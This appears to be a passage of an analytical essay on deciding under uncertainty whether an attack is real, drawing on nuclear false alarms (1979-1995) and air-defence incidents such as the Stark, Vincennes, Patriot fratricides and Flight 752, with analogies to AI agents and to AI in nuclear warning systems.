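Feuds end in a version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model where each side remembers only the other's latest opening move, as might happen when one generation of leaders replaces another. The longer the two sides have been interacting, the more chances there have been for an accident, so fighting becomes weaker evidence that either is hostile. Eventually a peaceful side acts peacefully whatever it has just seen. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern to the civil wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, who alternated between war and peace from the 1850s until they agreed to share power in 1957.

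| Share of peaceful acts that look aggressive | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | 78 | 3.9% |

Making mistakes ten times rarer barely reduces the time two peaceful sides spend in conflict. When mistakes are rare, an apparent act of aggression is stronger evidence of real hostility, so each conflict lasts longer.

Owners of AI agents could therefore gain more by sharing sensor readings than by making the sensors slightly more accurate. If B told A at once that it had seen what looked like an attack, A would at least know why B had responded, though B could be lying. Agents could also make occasional peaceful moves during a feud without waiting for the other side to go first. To keep the model simple, Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each side cares only about the current round. A more patient side might make such a move sooner,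 since it would value what it could learn from the response.

### How often fear has started a war

Very few wars seem to have begun because one side feared that the other was about to attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted three as pre-emptive: World War I, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

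Historians disagree about whether European leaders intended World War I. Christopher Clark describes them as sleepwalking into the war, while Fritz Fischer and his followers argue that German leaders wanted it. Jervis emphasizes the belief on the continent that whoever struck first would gain a major military advantage. Fearon points out that the same leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. They began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis, and even then they had strong political reasons not to strike first. He thinks this worry made a bargain harder to reach but did not cause the war by itself.

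Fearon considers preventive motives more common. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". *Why Nations Still Fight*, a study of the use of force between states since 1945, finds that miscalculation often causes war. But many miscalculations don't involve a false alarm. A rule about what to do when unsure whether an attack is coming would not stop a government that invades because it underestimates the resistance it will meet.

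If Reiter's count is roughly right, a lenient default would have prevented fewer than one war in twenty, though one of those might have been World War I. However, the count leaves out crises that ended peacefully, some of which a strict default could have turned into wars. Pre-emptive wars may be rare because leaders already tend to hold back when in doubt. If so, the record is evidence that restraint works, but the count alone is not enough to establish that this is the reason.

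AI could make pre-emptive wars more common by speeding up decisions. In 1914, about five weeks passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the outbreak of general war. Leaders had time to consult allies, change their minds and worry about being blamed for starting a war. AI agents that decide in seconds would have much less time for this unless their owners built in a delay. If, for illustration, speed made pre-emptive wars ten times as common and left the number of other wars unchanged, the pre-emptive share would rise from 4% to about 30%. However, fast agents might also exchange information and find a bargain more quickly. Faster decisions would not make a lenient default more useful against an attacker that has already decided to fight.

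### Third parties that neither side has noticed

Other agents may be watching A and B. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) analyses an agent that wants to survive for as long as possible and has located one other agent. The agent can strike the other, collaborate with it or do neither, but it can never be sure that it knows about every agent nearby.

An unobserved agent might punish A for striking B, or it might attack A only if A doesn't strike. Dam shows that A's best choice without such agents is guaranteed to remain best only if A thinks the probability that one of them will act is below some threshold. Without further assumptions, this threshold is always less than one half.

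In one of Dam's examples, A knows that B will keep attacking. Over three steps, A can expect to survive for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does not. Striking remains the better choice, whatever else A believes, only if the probability that an unobserved agent acts is at most 44.5%. If the example is extended to about 200 steps, that limit falls to 3.9%.

The same argument applies to restraint, so it does not favor leniency. It also allows for any third party, even one that helps A after one choice and attacks it after the other. But rival states usually have some idea which other powers are watching and how they are likely to react. If those powers would punish whoever struck first, A would have another reason to hold back. If one of them were waiting to attack whichever side looked weaker, A would have to count that risk against letting B strike first.

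## Nuclear false alarms and what stopped them

Reiter's count of wars leaves out the crises that could have led to war but did not. The best documented of these involve nuclear warning systems that reported an attack when none was coming. In every known case, the country that received the warning did not launch an attack. These cases are weaker evidence for a lenient default than they seem, because most of the people involved held back when they had good grounds to think the warning was false. Fewer of the cases support a policy of holding back while still in doubt.

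### Two American alarms

In the late 1970s the United States watched for missiles with satellites, which detected the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars, which tracked the missile some minutes later. A missile from Soviet territory took about 30 minutes to arrive, while one from a submarine near the coast could take far less. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, analysed the data and sent its results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The Pentagon and SAC also received some sensor data directly, so their officers could compare it with NORAD's results.

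*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three stages for evaluating a suspicious signal. Duty officers first discussed it in a missile display conference. If it might be a threat, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

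On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing computers appeared on NORAD's live screens. It showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, and the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began alerting other commands.

In a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers caught the error. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the data they received directly did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.) By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the president's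 airborne command post, without him aboard.

Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had access to the military's records, though he had a motive to reassure the president.

The second alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, as its procedures required. Its screens then cleared, but soon showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. The Pentagon's screens also began to show an attack.

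Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers fit no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, this step prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

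Investigators traced the fault to a chip in a communications device. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. Three days after the first false warnings, they returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

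One story from this period suggests that information from other sensors, rather than an official's own inclination to hold back, sometimes prevented a launch. Robert Gates, a former White House official, recounts in a memoir that Odom, a military assistant, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack. In a second call, Brzezinski was told that there were 2,200 missiles. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) places this on 9 November 1979, while Kimball places it on 3 June 1980.

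### Alarms that came from the sensors themselves

In both of these alarms the fault lay in the computers, and the sensor data contradicted them. An alarm is harder to dismiss when a sensor raises it. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the US west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which was predicted to land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), written that day, describes Odom picking up the phone and wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered bringing in Brown and Brzezinski but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

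The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, at a time when its leaders were unusually afraid of attack. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told the agency that its main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a satellite warning centre when the system reported one missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Land-based missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet radars could not detect them until late in their flight. Petrov had to report to his superiors within minutes, and he told them the alarm was a malfunction.

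He treated the warning as a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because he did not fully trust the new satellite system. The radars showed nothing, though it was too early for them to rule out an attack. In later interviews he said he had never been certain the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile engines.

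Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted the missile warning in 1983, chose what to report, and his superiors would still have had to believe a warning and order a launch. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates his role when it says that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, treat the incident as roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference that went no further.

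They rank the alarm of 25 January 1995 higher, as the equivalent of a missile attack conference. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin later reported that he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Russian officers followed the rocket for several minutes, until they could see that it was not heading for Russia, and Yeltsin did not order a launch.

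This is the only one of the four main alarms known to have reached a head of state as a possible attack in progress. It also left very little time. Barrett and colleagues estimate that if a submarine attacked from close by, Russia's leaders would have at most a minute after confirmed detection to order a coordinated response.

### A missile that really was fired

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile was in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes and came down near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. India admitted the accident two days later and eventually dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

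Pakistan's air force had tracked the missile, so its commanders had no reason to doubt their sensors, but they could not know whether India had fired it on purpose. Some press reports suggested that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something seemed amiss. This is the closest case to a lenient default, since Pakistan did not retaliate after an apparent attack by a rival whose intentions were unclear.

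The missile was unarmed, however, and it left Pakistan's forces intact, so Pakistan could wait at little risk, much like a lenient player in a repeated game. The two countries were also at peace. When they fired missiles at each other for several days in May 2025, a stray one would have been much harder to recognise as an accident.

### How often alarms occurred

Hart and Goldwater give official counts for the 18 months that include both American alarms:

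| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences about a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers therefore considered a possible threat about once every four days, and brought in senior commanders for fewer than 3% of these. Not all 3,850 conferences were false alarms. The routine ones dealt with events such as natural heat sources or changes to a sensor's position. One of the four threat assessments, in March 1980, began with four real Soviet missiles on a training launch. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

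Sources also differ in their counts. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), from Congress's auditors, lists the alarm of 6 June 1980 as a fifth threat assessment conference, while Brown's account to Carter mentions only a display conference that day. NORAD estimated that computer or communications faults produced false data two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of these incidents before June 1980.

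### From alarm rates to a yearly risk

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often such alarms might lead the United States or Russia to launch by mistake. For each type of alarm, the model multiplies the expected number per year by the probability of each further step needed for a launch. In a calm period, for example, a threat assessment conference would have to become a missile attack conference, and the leaders would then have to decide to launch. Adding the results gives a yearly rate of mistaken launches, x, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−x).

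| When a mistaken launch is possible | Mean yearly risk | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods and crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The range is wide because there is almost no evidence for some of the steps. Barrett and colleagues assume that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 begins in about 2% of years, with a range from 0% to 6%, and lasts 13 to 30 days. They take their alarm rates from 1977 to 1983, when the United States held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year about possible threats, and they assume that the Russian system works much like the American one. They have only one case, the Norwegian rocket, for estimating the chance that leaders would launch during a calm period. Their formula turns that one alarm without a launch into an average launch probability of one third. They have no cases for a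 crisis, so they treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which averages one half.

The model is more useful for showing why time matters. If it takes y minutes on average to resolve an alarm, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). With their central estimate of 3.5 minutes for y, and their most likely decision times when leaders are willing to act on one type of sensor, the results are:

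| Apparent attack | Minutes to decide | Chance that the alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles heading for the United States | 20 | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles heading for Russia | 16 | 1% |
| Submarine missiles heading for the United States | 3.25 | 40% |
| Submarine missiles heading for Russia | About 0 | Nearly 100% |

A typical year in that period had 149 display conferences about possible threats, or about nine in a three-week crisis. The chance that at least one of the nine stayed unresolved would be under 3% if they all looked like land-based missiles heading for the United States, and about 99% if they all looked like submarine-launched missiles. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) had earlier estimated that, if each side were ready to launch on warning, an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of long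 crises.

Barrett and colleagues also test a policy that resembles a lenient default. A country secretly lowers its alert level half the time, and during those periods it does not launch in response to a warning. If both countries do this, the median risk falls from 0.9% to 0.5% a year, and if only one does, it falls to 0.7%. Keeping submarines far from the other side's coast cuts the median to 0.3% if both do it. The model covers only mistaken launches, so it cannot show whether either policy would make a deliberate attack more likely.

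### Disbelief and restraint

In November 1979 and June 1980, American officers held back because they compared each warning with other sensors and concluded that it was false, not because they chose restraint while unsure. An agent with a strict default that required confirmation from a second sensor would also have held its fire. The two alarms therefore strongly support the use of independent sensors, but they are poor evidence about what to do when the sensors are inconclusive.

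The duty officer of 3 October 1979 and Petrov were in more doubt, and both chose the less alarming course. But both had some evidence against an attack. No second radar had confirmed the track off Oregon, and five missiles were far fewer than Petrov expected in a first strike. Yeltsin had the most to lose by waiting, but he was receiving new evidence as the rocket flew. Only Pakistan's commanders held back when they knew that a missile was real.

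Low tension also helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that the low tension made officers sceptical of the November 1979 warning from the start. In a severe crisis, the rules would have required less evidence from sensors. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the political situation, and that any two could justify a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, the intelligence would already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one sensor could be enough for such a warning.

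Blair also found that NORAD was worried enough about sabotage and jamming to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack. This is close to a strict default, since NORAD counted a loss of information as evidence against the other side. A broken sensor is good evidence of attack only if attacks cause failures much more often than ordinary faults do, even though the base rate of attack should rise in a crisis.

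SAC's response to the June alarms fell between striking and doing nothing. Missiles could destroy its bombers on the ground, so crews started their engines on any warning, however unlikely. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that this was necessary because SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air at all times. The precaution caused little disruption, like A's option of isolating part of its network. SAC later changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer first compared NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data.

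Such precautions are dangerous because the other side may notice them and respond. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers could see an American alert on their own systems and start a chain reaction. A US defense official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign, and the American reply called it inaccurate and unacceptable. The Soviet government answered that its concern had been genuine.

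### Launching on warning or riding out an attack

A country that detects an attack can launch its missiles before the incoming ones arrive, or it can ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two versions of the first policy. Launch on warning requires a signal from one type of sensor, either satellite or radar. Launch under attack requires both, so it is less prone to false alarms but leaves less time to decide. They assume that each country requires both signals in calm periods but only one in a crisis.

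Riding out an attack is the nuclear policy most like a lenient default. Waiting is much easier if enough weapons will survive a first strike, as Ellsberg's example of submarine missiles showed. Scientific American's *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983) argues that even America's land-based missiles were less vulnerable than many people claimed, because an attacker could not be sure its strike would work.

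Surviving weapons are of little use if nobody is left to order their launch. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the radars and command posts on the ground, which made it very important to use them in the first few minutes. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were killed. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the remaining missiles. Leaders who trusted such a system would have less reason to act on an uncertain warning, since retaliation would no longer depend on their survival. But it left the final decision to a handful of people and a great deal of automation, which worried Blair.

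Both sides of the debate about launch on warning accept that it involves a trade-off but disagree about its size. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) argues that keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes significantly raises the risk of a mistaken attack and has no appreciable security benefit. A Hudson Institute analysis describes a tension between the risk of accidents and the risk of deliberate nuclear use, in which measures against one can affect the other. The false alarms are evidence only about accidents and cannot show whether a rival would have attacked a country that had promised to wait.

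### Why the record flatters restraint

Researchers can study only the false alarms that ended well, because a full nuclear war might have left no records and no one to study them. A perfect record among the known cases would therefore look much the same whether restraint was very reliable or merely lucky.

The number of serious cases is also small. In Barrett and colleagues' formula, the average chance of a launch at the next serious alarm is 1/(n + 2) after n alarms without one. After ten such alarms, it would still be about 8%. Decades without a mistaken launch do not prove that the yearly risk is low either. If that risk were a constant 2%, there would still be a 45% chance of getting through 40 years without a mistaken launch. At 7% a year, the top of Barrett and colleagues' range, the chance would be about 5%.

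Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that the great powers avoided war during the Cold War because people managed a constantly high risk successfully, though sometimes only barely. This is plausible, but the absence of war alone doesn't show whether the risk was high and well managed or low.

A second bias also favors leniency. No nuclear attack has come since warning systems were built, so restraint has never been tested against a real one. Someone who ignored every warning would have been right as often as Petrov. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the June alarms well would have recognized a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown had a similar concern, telling Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

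Secrecy makes the record incomplete as well. On 28 May 1980, SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and screens at another command post showed 9,000. The public did not learn of this until 2012. Russian archives are much less open than American ones, so there may be Soviet alarms that nobody outside Russia knows about.

### Did the safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater thought the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people recognized the machines' errors. They pointed out that starting a bomber's engines is many steps away from sending it to attack, and that no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

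The political scientist Scott Sagan draws a less comforting lesson from the same alarms, which the National Security Archive summarises in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. He regards them as accidents to be expected in a complex system, and as symptoms of deeper problems in its design. If a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have launched bombers or done something worse. He also argues that defense officials learned too little because they preferred to blame a cheap chip or one person's mistake.

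The history of the two alarms supports Sagan's point about learning. Before November 1979, NORAD officials had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was turned down for lack of money. In March 1980, NORAD's commander reported that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. They may well have stopped test data from reaching live screens again, but within three months a different part of the system was producing false warnings of attack. NORAD later tested the suspected chip but could not reproduce the fault.

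Brown's memos contain both views. He suggested answering the public's questions by saying that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. In private, he told Carter that the June alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was very serious. These statements are compatible if the human checks were strong enough to make up for weak computers. The checks were strong enough in calm periods. The surviving cases cannot settle the part of Sagan's argument about whether they would have been strong enough in a crisis, with less time and a lower standard of evidence.

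### AI and human control of launch

By 2026, the main nuclear powers had said more about keeping humans in launch decisions than about using AI in warning systems. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. Russia did not join either statement. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but leave them to people. Late that year, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command without the support of the United States or Russia, but neither it nor the earlier commitments provide for inspections.

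Officers could catch the errors in 1979 and 1980 because they had data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. A promise to keep a human in the decision would not have been enough by itself, since Brzezinski was ready to recommend retaliation until he heard that other sensors showed no attack. If one AI system combined the satellite and radar data and gave officers a single assessment, they would lose that check. Using similar AI models for each sensor would also weaken it, because the models could make the same mistake.

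AI could also reduce the time available to decide. Kempkey and colleagues list hours-long decisions among the factors that kept Cold War crises under control, and expect AI to shorten them. They also acknowledge that AI could help leaders manage a crisis. If AI sped up the resolution of false alarms more than the rest of the decision, officers would have more time to spare. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, halving the average time to resolve an alarm would cut the share still unresolved after 3.25 minutes from 40% to about 16%.

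### How far the comparison with A and B goes

Like the officers, A and B must act on incomplete evidence within a deadline, with sensors that can share a fault and precautions that can alarm the other side. The main difference is that A's prediction that B will strike can be self-fulfilling, whereas an officer's belief doesn't affect whether a missile is in the air. A second radar can correct a false report of a missile, but a second copy of A that analysed B's code would probably make the same prediction as the first.

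Missiles also take time to arrive, so people can gather evidence about whether a warning is real. On 3 October 1979, the duty officer grew more confident that the alarm was false as the predicted moment of impact passed. A cyber-attack on A's network might do damage as soon as the first sign of it appears. A is also less able to withstand an attack than a country with submarines at sea, unless its owner has built an equivalent, such as a backup network that B cannot reach.

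Another difference is secrecy. Lowering alert levels half the time works only if the other side does not know when the forces are off alert. If B can read A's code and current state, it can wait until A is off alert. A's owner could avoid this by having A decide at random whether to ignore an alarm, and only once the alarm sounds. B would then know that A ignores half of its alarms, but not whether it would ignore the next one.

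## Air defence: shooting too soon and holding fire too long

Air-defence crews have both fired too soon and held their fire too long, so their record shows the harm restraint can do when an attack is real, which nuclear false alarms can't show. In May 1987 the American frigate USS Stark held its fire in the Persian Gulf, and an Iraqi jet hit it with two missiles. Less than fourteen months later, in the same waters, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

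### The Stark

Iraq and Iran were at war and both were attacking merchant ships, but Iraq was not an enemy of the United States. The official inquiry, which the US Navy (2018) released with parts blacked out, gives this sequence for the evening of 17 May:

| Local time | The Iraqi jet | The Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 21:03 | Is 43 nautical miles away | A sailor asks to radio the standard warning, and the officer in charge replies "No, wait" |
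| 21:05 | Turns toward the ship at about 32 miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Fires its first missile | The officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | Fires its second missile | The sailor radios two warnings |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit | The crew has fired nothing |

The attack killed 37 sailors. The rules of engagement had not required the crew to wait to be attacked before firing. Commanders had a duty to defend their ships against an imminent attack, and their orders included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Staff officers had also told the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

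The Stark is therefore a poor example of a lenient default. The officer in charge held fire because he expected the jet to fly past, as others had, not because he was unsure. His team was getting ready to collect data for a routine report. An officer with a strict default and the same expectation would have held fire too. The crew also neglected easy precautions, such as an early radio warning or a radar lock on the jet, that would not have committed them to firing. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the inquiry, concluded that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

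### New emphasis, much the same rules

A few days after the attack, the American commander in the Gulf said that his ships were on heightened alert but that the rules had not changed, as The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) reported. Later, revised rules "clarified" commanders' authority and emphasized that they did not have to be shot at before responding, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). A notice warned pilots that ignoring a ship's calls could put their aircraft at risk.

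The sentence about not absorbing a first attack applied to both ships, so the revision seems to have changed the emphasis more than what captains were allowed to do. Captains had another reason to pay attention, because the Navy reprimanded the Stark's captain and weapons officer and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

By May 1988, American forces in the Gulf also had a default label for aircraft. Crews were to identify every radar track that began in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The attack on the Stark was probably not the only reason, since American and Iranian forces had fought a battle in April.

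### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. A sailor gave the aircraft the standard label. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers heard about the aircraft roughly four minutes before that decision and had less than a minute to make the final choice. All of the about 290 people aboard died.

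The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a military transponder code, but he had left his equipment aimed at the airport while the airliner flew away from it, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The US Department of Defense compared what the crew reported with the ship's own recordings:

| | Crew's report | Ship's computer at launch |
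|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Military code linked to F-14s | Civilian code only |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and falling | 12,950 feet and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |

Navy medical experts suggested that the crew had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. Three other sailors supported the report that the aircraft was descending, though perhaps not independently. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

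Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the F-14 mistake had changed the outcome. He wrote that without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe applied an almost pure strict default when he wrote that Rogers had every right to link the aircraft to the gun battle "until proved otherwise. The proof never came."

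The written rules favoured holding fire. Crews needed positive identification before firing, unless an aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Rogers fired under that exception, inferring hostile intent partly from the aircraft's course and its silence. But silence was weak evidence. The airliner's pilots were busy climbing and probably not monitoring the civilian emergency frequency, and the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Ships arriving in the Gulf had been told that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military emergency frequency.

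The low base rate of attacks was also a reason to hold fire. In the month before, American ships had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. A captain could reasonably conclude that a challenged aircraft was probably military. But apparently none of the 125 had attacked a ship, since the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February. Under the formula that Barrett and colleagues apply to nuclear alarms, the next one had a less than 1% chance of attacking. The gun battle must have raised that chance, since Iranian jets had also flown during the fighting in April, but nobody can say by how much.

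If one counts only lives and assumes that an attack would have killed 37 people, as the one on the Stark did, firing would have saved lives on average only if the aircraft was at least about eight times as likely to be an attacker as an airliner. If a missile might have sunk the cruiser and killed most of its crew, the two would need to be only about equally likely. Either way, ruling out an airliner was at least as important as confirming a fighter, but the crew spent its few minutes trying to confirm a fighter.

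The investigators found no culpable conduct and recommended no change to the rules of engagement. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, ordered a correction to the guidance that labelled "all" tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. The investigators also wanted the large display screens to be able to show altitude, and airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf.

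### When the computer was wrong

The crew of the Vincennes believed something that contradicted their computer's correct data, whereas crews operating the American Patriot missile system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq trusted incorrect computer output.

On 22 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed and that Patriot's programmed criteria for such missiles were too wide. The airmen appear to have had no sign of the failure, which FlightGlobal (2004) reports may have been a loss of power. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) notes that another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.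 The system had reported a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000, but friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that this very low error rate still meant two allied aircraft shot down for nine missiles engaged.

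The automatic setting also stopped missiles. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or casualties. A system that was slower to fire might have spared the three airmen but let a missile through.

When identification failed, the default was to protect the battery. The Tornado sent no friendly reply, and the self-defence rules allowed the crew to fire on what the system had classified as an incoming missile. The UK Ministry of Defence lists those rules, the crew's training and the fact that the battery was working autonomously among the contributing factors. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

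Afterward the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairing the identification system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. The Vincennes case is a reason not to expect too much from more operator control, which helps only if someone checks the classification against separate evidence. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console but relied on what his colleagues were shouting.

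### Tehran, January 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier, and its air defences were on high alert for an American counterattack while civilian flights continued.

According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign the radar. The radar's bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the city. An Iranian commander said the operator took it for a cruise missile and had about ten seconds to decide. The operator tried to report the target, but the message never reached the command centre.

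Under the unit's procedures, an operator who could not reach the centre had no permission to fire, but the operator fired anyway under pressure. Tehran is the only one of these cases with a clearly lenient default for when contact fails. Software might follow such a rule more reliably than a frightened operator, provided that the rule is a fixed check on the weapon and not just something a neural network has learned to do most of the time.

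An Iranian court later sent the unit's commander to prison. Canadian investigators found no evidence of premeditation but considered Iran's account incomplete. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, then started an international effort to keep airliners away from conflict zones. Keeping them away reduces the number of airliners that could be shot down by mistake, without requiring any crew to hold its fire for longer.

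### How one error sets up the next

After a missed attack, commanders stress the duty to fire, and crews look harder for threats. After a wrongful shootdown, they add checks. Some of this is sensible, but a single disaster is weak evidence of how often attacks occur. The US Department of Defense calls the Iraqi attack on the Stark "erroneous", meaning that the pilot misidentified the ship and fired too soon. The attack gave American captains almost no information about what an Iranian aircraft would do, yet the investigators list it among the main reasons for Rogers's decision to fire.

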